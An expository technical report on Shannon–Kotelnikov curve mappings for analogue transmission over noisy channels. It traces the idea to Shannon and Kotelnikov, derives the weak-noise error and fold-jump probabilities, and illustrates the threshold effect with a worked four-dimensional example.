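# Shannon–Kotelnikov curve mappings and the threshold effect

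## What a curve mapping is and where the idea came from

A Shannon–Kotelnikov curve mapping sends one number over a noisy channel as several numbers. The transmitter maps the number x to a point s(x) in N-dimensional space and sends its N coordinates. As x varies over its range, s(x) traces a curve. Noise moves the received point off the curve, and the receiver estimates x by finding the point on the curve that was most probably sent.

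A long curve folded into a small space gives high accuracy while the noise is weak. Once the noise passes a certain level, accuracy collapses because the received point often lands near the wrong stretch of the curve. Engineers call this the threshold effect. The method is named after the American mathematician Claude Shannon and the Soviet radio engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov, who both worked on it in the late 1940s.

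### One number, several noisy coordinates

For example, a thermometer might report one reading by radio, scaled to a number x between 0 and 1. The transmitter can send N pulses and set the height of each one. The N heights are the coordinates s₁(x), s₂(x), …, s_N(x). Using more channel coordinates than source numbers is called dimension expansion. It is also called bandwidth expansion, because sending more pulses in the same time requires a wider band of frequencies.

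The channel adds a random error to each coordinate, so the receiver gets yᵢ = sᵢ(x) + nᵢ. In the standard model, the errors nᵢ are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. About two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ in magnitude and about 95% are smaller than 2σ, but an error of any size is possible.

Without a limit on power the problem would be trivial, because the transmitter could multiply x by a million and make the noise negligible. Floor and Ramstad (2009), in *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications*, therefore limit the average squared coordinate to some power P. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the average signal power per coordinate divided by σ², so it equals P/σ² when the transmitter uses all the power it is allowed. Engineers usually quote it in decibels,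 which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and doubling the ratio adds about 3.

The usual measure of performance is the mean squared error, the average of (x − x̂)², where x̂ is the receiver's estimate. Squaring gives large errors a heavy weight. One error of 0.2 contributes as much as ten thousand errors of 0.002, so a receiver that is nearly always accurate can still have a high mean squared error if it is occasionally very wrong.

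How should the receiver choose x̂? If the transmitter sent x, the probability density of receiving the point y is

(2πσ²)^(−N/2) · exp(−‖y − s(x)‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖y − s(x)‖ is the straight-line distance between the received point and the point sent. Maximum-likelihood decoding picks the x that makes this density largest. Only the distance depends on x, and the density falls as the distance grows, so the rule comes down to picking the nearest point on the curve. It works this simply because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every coordinate favours no direction in space.

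Nearest-point decoding does not always give the smallest mean squared error. A receiver that averages over all values of x, weighting each by its probability given y, has an error that is never larger and is smaller when the SNR is low. Floor and Ramstad still use nearest-point decoding because the averaging receiver is hard to analyse.

The speed of the curve is the length of the derivative s′(x), or how far the point moves per unit change in x. On a curve with speed 6, raising x by 0.01 moves the point by 0.06, so noise that pushes the received point 0.06 along the curve changes the estimate by only 0.01. A fast curve therefore reduces the estimation error caused by small noise, but since x covers a fixed range, a curve that is fast throughout has to be long.

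### Shannon's line in a square

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) contains the geometric argument for long curves and for their weakness. By the sampling theorem, a signal that lasts T seconds and contains no frequencies above W cycles per second is determined by 2TW sample values, which can serve as the coordinates of a single point. An hour of television with a bandwidth of 5 million cycles per second becomes one point in a space of 36 billion dimensions. The squared distance of a point from the origin is proportional to the signal's energy, so a limit on power confines the signals to a sphere. Noise surrounds each signal point with a small region of uncertainty.

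Messages are also points in their own space. A transmitter is then a mapping from message space to signal space, and a receiver is a mapping back. The transmitter must not map two messages to the same signal point, because the receiver could not tell them apart.

When the message has one dimension and the signal has two, the mapping is a line drawn in a square. Shannon's first example is double-sideband radio transmission, in which the signal coordinates come in equal pairs. It sends x to the point (x, x), so the line is the diagonal of the square. He remarked that this makes no significant use of the extra dimension, and a short calculation confirms this. The nearest point on the diagonal has both coordinates equal to the average of the two received values, and averaging two independent errors halves the mean squared error, from σ² to σ²/2. Sending √2·x in a single coordinate uses the same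 total energy and also gives σ²/2, so the second coordinate has no advantage over extra energy in the first.

Frequency modulation, in which the message sets the frequency of a wave of constant strength, does better. Shannon drew it as a line in three dimensions. The line starts at unit distance from the origin on the first axis, follows a circular arc to the second axis, and then follows another arc to the third. Its length grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but it is still much shorter than it could be because it stays on the surface of the sphere and leaves the interior empty.

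To fill the interior, the line has to go back and forth. Shannon illustrated this with a line winding through a square but gave no dimensions. A simple version makes five horizontal passes across a square of side 1, at heights 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, joined at alternate ends by vertical links. This line is 6 units long, compared with 1.41 for the diagonal. If x increases from 0 to 1 at a constant rate along the line, noise that shifts the received point 0.06 along it causes an error of 0.01 in x. The same shift along the diagonal would cause an error of 0.042.

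Noise also pushes the point sideways, off the line. Suppose the transmitted point lies halfway along the second pass. A sideways push of 0.12 causes no error, because the transmitted point is still the nearest point on the line. With a push of 0.13, the received point is closer to the neighbouring pass, where the nearest point is 1.25 units forward or back along the line, so the error in x jumps from zero to 0.21.

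Each pass is a fold of the curve, a stretch that runs close to another stretch representing quite different values. The fold spacing Δ is the smallest straight-line distance between two folds, here 0.25. A leap from one fold to another is a fold jump. Adding passes makes the curve longer and brings the folds closer together. With nine passes, the length rises from 6 to 10, so small errors shrink by two fifths, but the sideways push needed to cause a jump halves to 0.0625.

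Shannon concluded that any system that tries to make full use of a wider band will suffer a threshold effect. As long as the noise stays below a critical value, its effect is small relative to the length of the line. At that value, the receiver can no longer tell which portion of the line contains the message. He added that engineers already knew the threshold effect well from pulse-code modulation, which sends samples as digits.

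This is an argument from a picture, and he did not calculate the error of any particular curve. Nor is the critical value as sharp as the picture suggests when the noise is Gaussian, because a large enough push can then occur at any noise level, however rarely. What changes with σ is how often it occurs. (The same paper notes that the threshold sharpens as a system approaches the best performance possible, a point that needs many dimensions to explain.)

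A second threshold appears a few paragraphs later and is easy to confuse with the first. It arises when the transmitted signal has fewer coordinates than the message, as when a single number must describe a point in a square. Georg Cantor had shown that this can be done exactly by alternating the decimal digits of the two coordinates to form one long decimal. However, his mapping is not continuous, and by a theorem in topology, no continuous one-to-one mapping can take a region into one of lower dimension.

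The winding line gives a rougher method. The transmitter finds the point on the line nearest to the message and sends that point's position along the line. Small changes in the message cause small changes in the signal until the message crosses the midline between two passes of the line, where the signal jumps. This jump happens in the transmitter, even without noise. In dimension expansion, the transmitter is continuous, and only channel noise can carry the received point across the midline. Shannon blurred this difference by using the word "threshold" for both and attributing the threshold effects he had been describing to "the necessary discontinuity".

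Dimension-reducing mappings send several source numbers over fewer channel coordinates, which compresses the source but makes some error unavoidable. The rest of this report covers dimension expansion.

### Kotelnikov's dissertation

Shannon supplied the picture, but a method for computing the errors already existed in Kotelnikov (1947), *The Theory of Optimum Noise Immunity*, a Moscow doctoral dissertation that few people outside the Soviet Union could have read. Kotelnikov asked how far one could reduce the effect of noise by improving the receiver and by changing the form of the signals while keeping their power fixed.

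Kotelnikov divided messages into three kinds: discrete symbols, as in telegraphy; single numbers that can take any value in a range, such as temperatures and pressures reported by a remote instrument; and whole waveforms, as in telephony. Curve mappings address the second kind. He also wrote each signal as a sum of standard waveforms multiplied by coefficients, which he called the signal's coordinates. If the shape of a signal depends on one number, its coordinates trace a curve as the number varies. He assumed Gaussian noise on the grounds that a great many short, randomly timed impulses overlap in a receiver, as they do in vacuum tubes and warm conductors, and the laws of large numbers apply to their sum.

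For each type of signal, Kotelnikov asked how well an ideal receiver would perform, meaning one that corrupts the message as little as the noise allows. No real receiver can do better, so the result measures how well that type of signal resists noise, regardless of how well any particular receiver is built.

The error in a single transmitted number can rarely be calculated exactly, so Kotelnikov split the problem by the strength of the noise, and the later theory rests on this split. Two of his chapters deal with weak noise, first in general and then system by system, and another deals with strong noise and compares the two sets of formulas. Floor and Ramstad explain that noise counts as weak when the error in the recovered number varies gradually with the size of the noise. This weak-noise error comes from movement along the correct fold. Strong noise causes jumps to another fold, as in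 the square, which the literature calls anomalous errors. Each part of the error is far easier to estimate than the total, and the weak-noise part depends only on the speed of the curve, not its shape. Floor and Ramstad use a spiral to show the tradeoff between the two parts. Stretching the spiral reduces the weak-noise error, but under a power limit the extra length has to fit into the same space, so the arms come closer together and jumps become more likely. A straight line has no second fold, so jumps cannot occur on it.

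Two of the systems that Kotelnikov analysed under both kinds of noise were in practical use, and both show the threshold clearly. In pulse-position modulation, which he called pulse-time modulation, the transmitter sends one short pulse, and the number being sent determines when it arrives. Weak noise shifts the apparent peak of the pulse slightly, but strong noise can create a false peak elsewhere in the interval that is higher than the true one. The receiver then outputs a number that may lie anywhere in the range. A shorter pulse gives finer timing, but it uses more bandwidth and leaves more places where a false peak can arise.

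Frequency modulation behaves in much the same way. Weak noise slightly shifts the estimated frequency, while strong noise can make a very different frequency fit the received wave better than the true one. Engineers worked on this problem for decades. Klapper (1970), in *Selected Papers on Frequency Modulation*, describes a large research effort, driven especially by space and military communication, to build receivers with feedback loops that would keep working with weaker signals.

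Kotelnikov wrote in the preface that he presented the dissertation to the academic council of the Molotov Energy Institute in Moscow in January 1947. Nikitov and Nazarov (2025), in *Academician V.A. Kotelnikov's works (1932–1946)*, put the defence in 1946 and say that the text was ready by that autumn. The dissertation was not published as a Russian book until 1956. R. A. Silverman translated it into English, and Dobrushin and Prelov's encyclopedia entry *Noise immunity* lists that edition under McGraw-Hill, 1959. Shannon's winding line therefore reached English readers ten years before Kotelnikov's way of calculating with it.

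Nikitov and Nazarov go further and argue that Shannon rediscovered both the basic principles of Kotelnikov's theory and the sampling theorem, which Kotelnikov had proved in 1932. Their article is commemorative, and Nikitov works at the institute named after Kotelnikov. The dates do support Kotelnikov's priority on the sampling theorem and the analysis of errors. Shannon's paper remains the usual source for the argument that a line must fold to fill the space and that this folding causes a threshold.

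The name "Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping" is much more recent than either man's work. Tor Ramstad, a Norwegian telecommunications engineer, proposed the term "Shannon mappings" in an article in Telektronikk's *Information Theory and its Applications* (2002), where he acknowledged that his group had begun its work without knowing of Shannon's idea. The joint name was in use by 2007, when it appeared in the title of a Norwegian doctoral thesis, *On the Design and Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Joint-Source-Channel Coding*.

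## How to compute the error when the noise is small

When the noise is weak, the error depends only on the noise level σ and the speed v of the curve at the point sent. The derivation uses little more than the fact that a smooth curve is nearly straight over short distances. Kotelnikov analyzed this error for one number, and Floor and Ramstad extended his analysis to several numbers sent at once.

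### From the tangent to the formula

Suppose the transmitter sends the number x₀. The receiver gets y = s(x₀) + n, where n is the list of N noise values. Near x₀ the curve stays close to its tangent, the straight line that touches it at s(x₀) and points the way it is heading:

s(x) ≈ s(x₀) + (x − x₀) · s′(x₀).

With the tangent standing in for the curve, nearest-point decoding means choosing the x that minimises ‖n − (x − x₀)s′(x₀)‖². Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

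x̂ − x₀ = n · s′(x₀) / ‖s′(x₀)‖².

The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Now write v for the speed ‖s′(x₀)‖, and t for s′(x₀)/v, an arrow of length 1 along the tangent. The error becomes

x̂ − x₀ = (n · t) / v.

The quantity n · t is the projection of the noise onto the tangent, meaning the part of the push that points along the curve. It is a weighted sum of N independent Gaussian errors, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It therefore has mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the direction of the curve and however many coordinates there are. The rest of the noise is perpendicular to the curve and has no effect on the estimate. Dividing by v converts a distance along the curve into a change in x, so the error has standard deviation σ/v, and

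mean squared error = σ²/v².

(In Floor and Ramstad's version for constant speed, the letter α stands first for v² and then for v. Anyone checking the formula against their paper should substitute v.)

On a given curve, a tenfold rise in SNR cuts the mean squared error tenfold, as it does for a straight line. Floor and Ramstad found the same relationship at high SNR when they simulated a mapping of two numbers onto three coordinates.

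The formula also explains why a shorter pulse gives finer timing in pulse-position modulation. *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics* (Merhav, 2010) makes the same tangent approximation for a pulse whose delay carries the message. The squared speed is then W²E, where E is the pulse's energy and W measures its bandwidth. Halving the pulse's width at the same energy doubles its bandwidth, so the typical timing error halves.

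### A running example in four dimensions

For a curve on which every quantity can be worked out, let x be a position on a circle of circumference 1, such as a compass bearing written as a fraction of a full turn. The values 0 and 1 are then the same, and the error between 0.99 and 0.01 is 0.02. The transmitter sends four coordinates:

s(x) = (cos 2πx, sin 2πx, cos 2πax, sin 2πax)/√2, with a = 10.

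The curve works like a clock with two hands. The first pair of coordinates gives the direction of a slow hand, which turns once as x goes from 0 to 1. The second pair gives the direction of a fast hand, which turns ten times. *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* (Campello, Torezzan and Costa, 2013) uses the family this curve belongs to as an example. Every point on the curve lies at distance 1 from the origin, so the average power per coordinate is ¼. At σ = 0.05 the SNR is 0.25/0.0025 = 100, or 20 decibels.

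Differentiating each coordinate and adding the squares gives

v² = (2π)²(1 + a²)/2 = 2π² · 101 ≈ 1,994,

so the speed is about 44.7 everywhere. A plain circle of the same radius, (cos 2πx, sin 2πx), uses the same total energy and has speed 2π, or about 6.28. At σ = 0.05 the typical (root-mean-square) errors are

- 0.05/44.7 ≈ 0.0011 for the four-dimensional curve
- 0.05/6.28 ≈ 0.0080 for the plain circle.

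For a compass bearing, the root-mean-square error is about 0.4 degrees with the longer curve and 2.9 degrees with the plain circle. The mean squared errors differ by a factor of about 50, so the plain circle would need about 50 times the energy to match the longer curve.

Almost all the gain comes from the fast hand. Alone, it would have a speed of 44.4 and an error of 0.00113, compared with 0.00112 for both hands together. The receiver still needs the slow hand to tell which of the ten turns the fast hand is on.

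For example, suppose the transmitter sends x₀ = 0, which puts the point at (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0), and the channel adds the noise (0.03, −0.02, 0.04, 0.06). The unit tangent at this point is (0, 0.0995, 0, 0.995). The noise has length 0.081, but its projection onto the tangent is 0.058, and dividing that by 44.7 gives an error of 0.00129. An exact search for the nearest point on the curve gives 0.00122, which differs slightly because the curve bends.

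### The Cramér–Rao bound

A different receiver could not do much better in weak noise. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the mean squared error of every unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors average to zero whatever value was sent. The bound is the reciprocal of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the received data changes with x. The more sharply it changes, the more precisely a receiver can estimate x.

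To calculate it, take the logarithm of the Gaussian density for y. Apart from a constant, this is −‖y − s(x)‖²/2σ². Its derivative with respect to x, at the value sent, is n · s′(x)/σ². The Fisher information is the average square of this derivative. Since n · s′(x) has variance σ²v², the average is v²/σ², and the bound is

mean squared error ≥ σ²/v².

This is exactly the weak-noise error. On an infinite straight line travelled at constant speed, nearest-point decoding attains the bound at any noise level. On a folded curve the match is only approximate and needs a high SNR, as Merhav explains in *Weak-Noise Modulation-Estimation of Vector Parameters* (2019). *Projections, Dissections and Bandwidth Expansion Mappings*, by Campello, Vaishampayan and Costa, gives the condition that the noise is smaller than the distance between two segments of the curve. This condition is loose, because noise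 of just over half that distance can already cause a fold jump.

The bound is a poor estimate of the error when the noise is strong. It depends only on the derivative at the point sent, not on the curve's other folds, so the true error can be far above it. The true error can also be below it, because the bound does not apply to biased receivers. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a receiver that always outputs ½ has a squared error of at most ¼, while σ²/v² grows without limit as the noise increases.

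### Length matters, bending does not

The weak-noise error depends only on the curve's speed, so bending the curve without stretching it leaves the error unchanged, as Floor and Ramstad point out. Coiling a tape measure does not change the spacing of its marks, so a slip of one millimetre along the tape causes the same misreading whether the tape is straight or coiled.

If x ranges over an interval of length 1 and the point moves along the curve at constant speed, that speed equals the curve's length L, and the mean squared error is σ²/L². For the diagonal of Shannon's square, L is √2, so the error is σ²/2.

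The only reason to bend the curve is the limit on power. A straight line as long as the curve in the running example would have the same weak-noise error, but its ends would lie 22 units from the origin. If x were spread evenly along it, its average energy would be L²/12, or about 166, compared with 1 for the folded curve. At an energy of 1, a straight line can be only √12 ≈ 3.46 units long, which gives a typical error of 0.0144 at σ = 0.05.

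Length plays this simple role only when the transmitter sends a single number. Merhav tried to derive a similar lower bound for two numbers, using the area of a surface in place of the length of a curve, but could not. One reason is that stretching a surface in one direction and squeezing it in the other can preserve its area while making one of the two numbers much harder to estimate.

### Sources that favour some values

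So far every value of x has been equally likely. If some values are more common than others, the transmitter can spend more of the curve on them. Let f(x) be the probability density of the source and v(x) the speed at x. The average weak-noise error is

σ² ∫ f(x)/v(x)² dx,

and the length of the curve is L = ∫ v(x) dx. The problem is to share out a fixed length so that the average error is as small as possible.

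Suppose the transmitter raises the speed near x slightly. The integrand f/v² falls at the rate 2f/v³ per unit of extra speed. If this rate were higher at one value of x than at another, moving a little length from the second place to the first would reduce the average. At the optimum the rate must therefore be the same everywhere, so v³ is proportional to f:

v(x) = L · f(x)^(1/3) / ∫ f(u)^(1/3) du.

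A value eight times as common as another should get only twice the speed. Substituting this speed into the average gives the smallest possible error,

(σ²/L²) · (∫ f(x)^(1/3) dx)³.

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, confirms that this is the minimum over all possible speeds:

∫ f^(1/3) dx = ∫ (f/v²)^(1/3) · v^(2/3) dx ≤ (∫ f/v² dx)^(1/3) · (∫ v dx)^(2/3).

Cubing both sides and dividing by L² gives the result. The same law applies to quantisers, which round each value to the nearest entry in a fixed list. *Distributed Quantization Networks* (2012) uses Hölder's inequality to show that the density of entries in the best list is proportional to the cube root of f.

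Suppose 90% of the values are spread evenly over the lower half of the range and 10% evenly over the upper half. The densities are 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9, so the best speeds have a ratio equal to the cube root of 9, about 2.08. These speeds are 1.35L in the lower half and 0.65L in the upper half, and they reduce the mean squared error by 27% compared with constant speed.

Making the speed proportional to f itself would multiply the error by 2.8 in this example, because the rare values would get so little of the curve that their large errors would outweigh the gain on the common ones. On a range of length 1, speed proportional to f is never better than constant speed, because it gives an average error of (σ²/L²)∫(1/f)dx, and the integral is never less than 1.

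The transmitter can keep a constant-speed curve and distort x before sending it. Campello and colleagues do this for a Gaussian source with a companding function, which they credit to David Sakrison's 1970 notes on analogue communication. The function has slope proportional to f^(1/3), so it spreads common values apart and squeezes rare ones together. The receiver decodes as usual and then reverses the distortion. On a curve like the running example, whose points all have the same energy, this changes neither the power nor the fold spacing, because the curve stays the same and only the values assigned to its points change.

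For a Gaussian source, the weak-noise formula is unreliable at extreme values of x. The density falls towards zero there, and the best speed falls with it, so a small shift along the curve can cause a very large change in x.

### When the tangent is a bad substitute

Even where the speed is constant, the curve bends away from its tangent. Curvature, written κ, measures how sharply it bends and is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point. Noise that pushes the received point towards the centre of that circle increases the error in x, and noise that pushes it outwards reduces the error. In the worked transmission, the noise pushed the point outwards, so the exact error was smaller than the tangent estimate. At the centre, every nearby point on the arc is equally close, so the receiver has no basis for choosing among them.

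Pushes in the two directions largely cancel on average. Floor and Ramstad (2021), in *Tools for Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings*, found that the remaining correction to the mean squared error, as a fraction of σ²/v², is of order (σκ)². They advise keeping the radius of curvature larger than the usual size of the noise, and preferably much larger. In the running example, the curvature is about 1.40, so the radius is 0.71, about eight times the typical sideways push of 0.087 at σ = 0.05. Adding the next term of the expansion after the tangent raises the computed mean squared error by only about half a percent.

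The tangent formula is less accurate for Shannon's winding line if half-circles join its passes. With passes 0.25 apart, each turn has a radius of only 0.125. At the same noise level, (σκ)² is 0.16 on the turns, so the formula is doubtful there. For this reason, Floor and Ramstad suggest that Shannon's design may not be the most convenient one.

A closed curve can also cause large errors at the ends of the range. It suits a compass bearing, but if x is a temperature, the lowest and highest readings map to the same point, and a little noise can turn one into the other. Campello and colleagues avoided this by using only part of each closed curve, which leaves a gap between the extremes. In their simulations, scaling the range by a factor of 0.7 to 0.8 was enough. The speed falls by the same factor, so the weak-noise mean squared error rises by 56% to 104%.

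Correcting for bending or for the ends cannot account for fold jumps, because a tangent line has no second fold to jump to. In the running example, the nearest folds represent values about 0.1 away from the one sent, so a single jump causes an error roughly 90 times the typical weak-noise error.

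## How to compute the chance and cost of a fold jump

The straight-line distance between two folds determines how often the receiver jumps from one to the other, and the distance along the curve determines how large the resulting error is.

### Near in space, far along the curve

In the running example, raising x from 0 to 0.1 moves the point 4.47 units along the curve. The fast hand makes one full turn while the slow hand turns 36 degrees. The two points therefore differ only in where the slow hand is, and the straight-line distance between them is 0.437, less than a tenth of the distance along the curve.

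Campello and colleagues give a formula for the straight-line distance between any two points on the surface that holds curves of this type. If two values of x differ by d, the formula for the running example is

D(d) = √(2 sin²(πd) + 2 sin²(10πd)).

For very small d, D is 44.7·d, the same as the distance along the curve. As d grows, D climbs to about 1.43 near d = 0.05, when the fast hand points the opposite way, and then drops to a minimum of 0.435 at d = 0.0991. This minimum comes about 3 degrees before the fast hand completes its turn, because the slow hand is then a little closer to its starting position. At the later minima, near d = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, D is 0.83, 1.14 and 1.34.

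The fold spacing Δ is the smallest of these minima, 0.435. Since D depends only on the difference d, every point on the curve has one fold 0.435 away that represents a value 0.0991 higher and another at the same distance that represents a value 0.0991 lower.

### The chance of crossing halfway

Let s₀ be the transmitted point and s₁ the nearest point on a neighbouring fold, at distance Δ. The receiver gets s₀ + n. This is closer to s₁ than to s₀ when

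‖n − (s₁ − s₀)‖² < ‖n‖².

Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖n‖² leaves 2n · (s₁ − s₀) > Δ². Now write u for (s₁ − s₀)/Δ, an arrow of length 1 pointing from s₀ towards s₁. The condition becomes

n · u > Δ/2.

So a jump needs the noise to push the point more than halfway towards the neighbouring fold. Like the projection onto the tangent, n · u is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of a push that large is

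Q(Δ/2σ), where Q(z) = (1/√2π) ∫ exp(−t²/2) dt, taken from z to infinity.

Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. It is 0.16 at z = 1, 0.023 at 2, 0.0013 at 3 and 0.00003 at 4. It never exceeds ½·exp(−z²/2), so the chance of a jump is at most ½·exp(−Δ²/8σ²). Halving σ multiplies the exponent by four, so jumps quickly become rare as the noise falls.

The derivation treats the receiver as comparing two points, when it actually compares two whole folds. This simplification makes no difference where neighbouring folds are parallel, because moving along one fold is matched by moving along the other. In the running example, neighbouring folds are within about 5 degrees of parallel.

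Suppose again that the transmitter sends x = 0, and that the noise affects only the second coordinate, which turns the slow hand. Noise of 0.22 gives an error of about 0.0005, while noise of 0.24 gives an error of about 0.0995, roughly 200 times as large. Between these two noise values, the slow hand passes 18 degrees, half of the 36 degrees that separate one turn of the fast hand from the next, and the receiver assigns the fast hand to the wrong turn.

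The chance of a jump depends only on the part of the sideways noise that points towards a neighbouring fold, not on its total length. Floor and Ramstad surround the curve with a tube of radius r, which does not intersect itself as long as the folds are more than 2r apart and the curve's radius of curvature is everywhere greater than r. No jump can occur if the sideways noise stays inside a tube of radius Δ/2, so the tube is a safe guide for design, but the chance of leaving it overestimates the jump rate. At σ = 0.05 in the running example, the sideways noise leaves the tube about once in 3,500 transmissions, but the receiver jumps only about once in 74,000, because the neighbouring folds lie in just two directions and most of the noise that leaves the tube points elsewhere.

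### Adding up the neighbours and the cost

If a point has K neighbouring folds at distance Δ, the chance of a jump is approximately K·Q(Δ/2σ). Designers of digital signals use the same kind of sum to estimate error probability, and Björnson (2018) gives two versions in *TSKS01 Digital Communication*. The union bound adds a Q term for every other signal the transmitter could have sent and always overestimates the error probability. The nearest-neighbour approximation includes only the signals at the minimum distance. According to TU Berlin's *Error Probability*, the ratio of the true probability to this approximation tends to 1 as the SNR increases.

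The union bound overestimates because it counts some noise more than once. In the running example, noise that moves the received point more than halfway to the fold 0.83 away usually leaves that point nearer the fold in between, and the term for that nearer fold already includes this noise.

A jump costs the square of the difference in x between the two folds. Call that difference J, which is 0.0991 in the running example. The total error is then

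mean squared error ≈ σ²/v² + K · Q(Δ/2σ) · J².

This formula approximates an exact identity. The mean squared error equals the probability of no jump times the average squared error without a jump, plus the probability of a jump times the average squared error with a jump. The formula replaces the probability of no jump with 1, the average squared error without a jump with the weak-noise error, and the average squared error with a jump with J². All three replacements are accurate while jumps are rare.

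On most curves, J and the number of neighbours vary from place to place. Floor and Ramstad's definition therefore takes the product of the jump probability and the squared error at each x and averages it over the source. On Shannon's five-pass line, for example, a jump next to a vertical link lands only 0.25 units further along the line and changes x by 0.04. A jump at the far end of the pass lands 2.25 units further along and changes x by 0.375. The average of J² along a pass is 0.053. The three middle passes have two neighbours each and the two outer passes have one, so the average is 1.6 neighbours per pass. Ignoring the short links, the jump term for this line is about 0.084·Q(0.125/σ).

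The same division of errors appears in current designs that use several curves. In *Low-Latency Joint Source-Channel Coding with Multiple Constant Curvature Curves*, Buvarp and Werner (2026) spread the range of x over separate curves, each traced at constant speed. They split the received information into a part that identifies the right curve and a part that locates x along it.

### The threshold in the running example

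With v² = 1,994, K = 2, Δ = 0.435 and J = 0.0991, the formula gives the figures below. Errors are mean squared errors in millionths. The last column gives the weak-noise error of the plain circle, which has no folds to jump between, at the same total energy.

| σ | SNR (dB) | Chance of a jump | Weak-noise error | Jump error | Total | Plain circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 21.9 | 1 in 19 million | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.80 | 41 |
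| 0.05 | 20.0 | 1 in 74,000 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 63 |
| 0.06 | 18.4 | 1 in 3,500 | 1.81 | 2.83 | 4.64 | 91 |
| 0.07 | 17.1 | 1 in 530 | 2.46 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 124 |
| 0.08 | 15.9 | 1 in 150 | 3.21 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 162 |
| 0.10 | 14.0 | 1 in 34 | 5.02 | 291 | 296 | 253 |

At σ = 0.05, the chance of a jump is 0.000014 and the total error is 0.0000014. Although rare, jumps already account for a tenth of this total because each one contributes as much as several thousand ordinary errors.

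Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.1 quadruples the weak-noise error and raises the chance of a jump about 2,200-fold, to 3%. The folded curve's total error rises 213-fold, to 0.0003, while the plain circle's error rises only fourfold. The folded curve's error is about 46 times smaller than the circle's at a noise of 0.05, but 17% larger at 0.1.

The weak-noise and jump errors are equal near σ = 0.058, an SNR of 18.7 decibels. Half the fold spacing is then about 3.8 times σ, and the receiver jumps once in 5,800 transmissions. This is a natural place to put the threshold, although the error changes gradually there. In the table, the error rises fastest just beyond this point, between σ = 0.06 and σ = 0.07, where each decibel of SNR lost adds 4.9 decibels of error. The folded curve still has less error than the circle until σ reaches about 0.096. A curve can therefore be well past its threshold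 and still be the better choice if the alternative curve is short enough.

Above the threshold, the mean squared error describes the receiver's behavior poorly. If x is a compass bearing and σ is 0.1, about 97% of the readings have a typical error of 0.8 degrees and the other 3% are wrong by about 36 degrees. The root-mean-square error of 6.2 degrees is typical of neither group. *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Performance and Probability of Anomaly in Parameter Estimation* (2023) points out that many published bounds combine the two kinds of error in this way, and it treats them separately. This also lets a designer set an acceptable jump rate first and then choose Δ to meet it.

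### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula allows jumps only to the nearest folds. For equally spaced parallel folds, the chance of landing exactly m folds away on one side is

Q((m − ½)Δ/σ) − Q((m + ½)Δ/σ).

Abou Saleh, Alajaji and Chan use this expression in *Hybrid Digital-Analog Source-Channel Coding with One-to-Three Bandwidth Expansion* for a transmitter that rounds its number to one of a set of levels. They weight each term by m² because the squared error from being off by m levels is m² times that from being off by one.

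In the running example the folds lie around a circle rather than side by side, so the fold we land on depends on how far noise turns the slow hand. Landing two folds away takes a turn of about 54 degrees, and landing three away about 90. At σ = 0.1, the chance of landing two or more folds away is about 1 in 100 million, so ignoring such jumps makes almost no difference. At σ = 0.2 they add about 5% to the error. At σ = 0.3 the formula gives an error of 0.0046, but including the longer jumps raises it to about 0.0070. Floor and Ramstad leave them out on the grounds that a system in which they are common is already operating far from its best.

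With much stronger noise, the formula is hardly better than a guess. Q can never exceed ½, so with two neighbours the jump term cannot exceed J², or 0.0098. But as the noise grows, the estimate becomes equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, and the actual mean squared error approaches 1/12, or 0.083. The weak-noise term has no upper limit, so it eventually becomes too large. At some very high noise level the two errors must cancel, but agreement there would not show that the formula works.

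Nearest-point decoding is also a poor choice in that region. Abou Saleh and colleagues use the averaging receiver, but they could find no workable formula for its error. For a spiral in two dimensions, they use the sum of weak-noise and jump errors only above an SNR of 10 decibels. Below that, they use the error of the best linear system, which was close in their simulations.

Jumps near the ends of the range need separate treatment. If x is a temperature and the mapping uses the whole closed curve, a jump backwards from 0.05 lands near 0.95 and causes an error of 0.9 instead of 0.1. About a tenth of jumps cross the point where the ends of the range meet, but they raise the average squared error of a jump ninefold, from 0.0098 to 0.089.

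Leaving an unused gap on the curve between the two extremes of x removes those jumps. If x covers only 80% of the curve, each remaining jump changes x by 0.124 instead of 0.0991, which raises its squared error by 56%. But points near either end now have a neighbour on only one side, so the average number of neighbours falls from 2 to 1.75. Together, these changes make the jump term 37% larger than for a compass bearing on the full curve. The noise level matters much more, since near the threshold a rise of about 2% in σ has the same effect.

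### Calculation against simulation

Floor and Ramstad tested this kind of estimate on a system that sends two Gaussian numbers over three noisy coordinates. The transmitter treats the two numbers as a point in a plane and rounds it to the nearest of several points along a spiral. It sends the chosen point's index along the spiral on one coordinate and the two rounding errors, amplified, on the other two.

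In channel space the signals form a stack of parallel flat sheets, one for each rounding point. Each sheet plays the part of a fold. Noise within a sheet causes a small error in the leftovers, and noise of more than half the gap between sheets puts the receiver on the wrong one. Let Δ be that gap and δ the distance between successive rounding points. (Floor and Ramstad use the letter Δ for the second distance, which makes their formula easy to misread.) In this notation their jump error is

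δ² · Q(Δ/2σ).

The general formula applies here too. A jump to either of the two neighbouring sheets adds δ² to the total squared error. The factor of 2 from having two neighbours cancels when the error is averaged over the two source numbers.

They optimised the design for one SNR, then kept it fixed while varying the noise. They plotted the simulated performance beside the calculated curve and found that the two agree well at high SNR, but they give no numerical measure of the fit. The case is also favourable, because the sheets are flat and the weak-noise formula is exact on them, so any discrepancy would have to come from the jumps.

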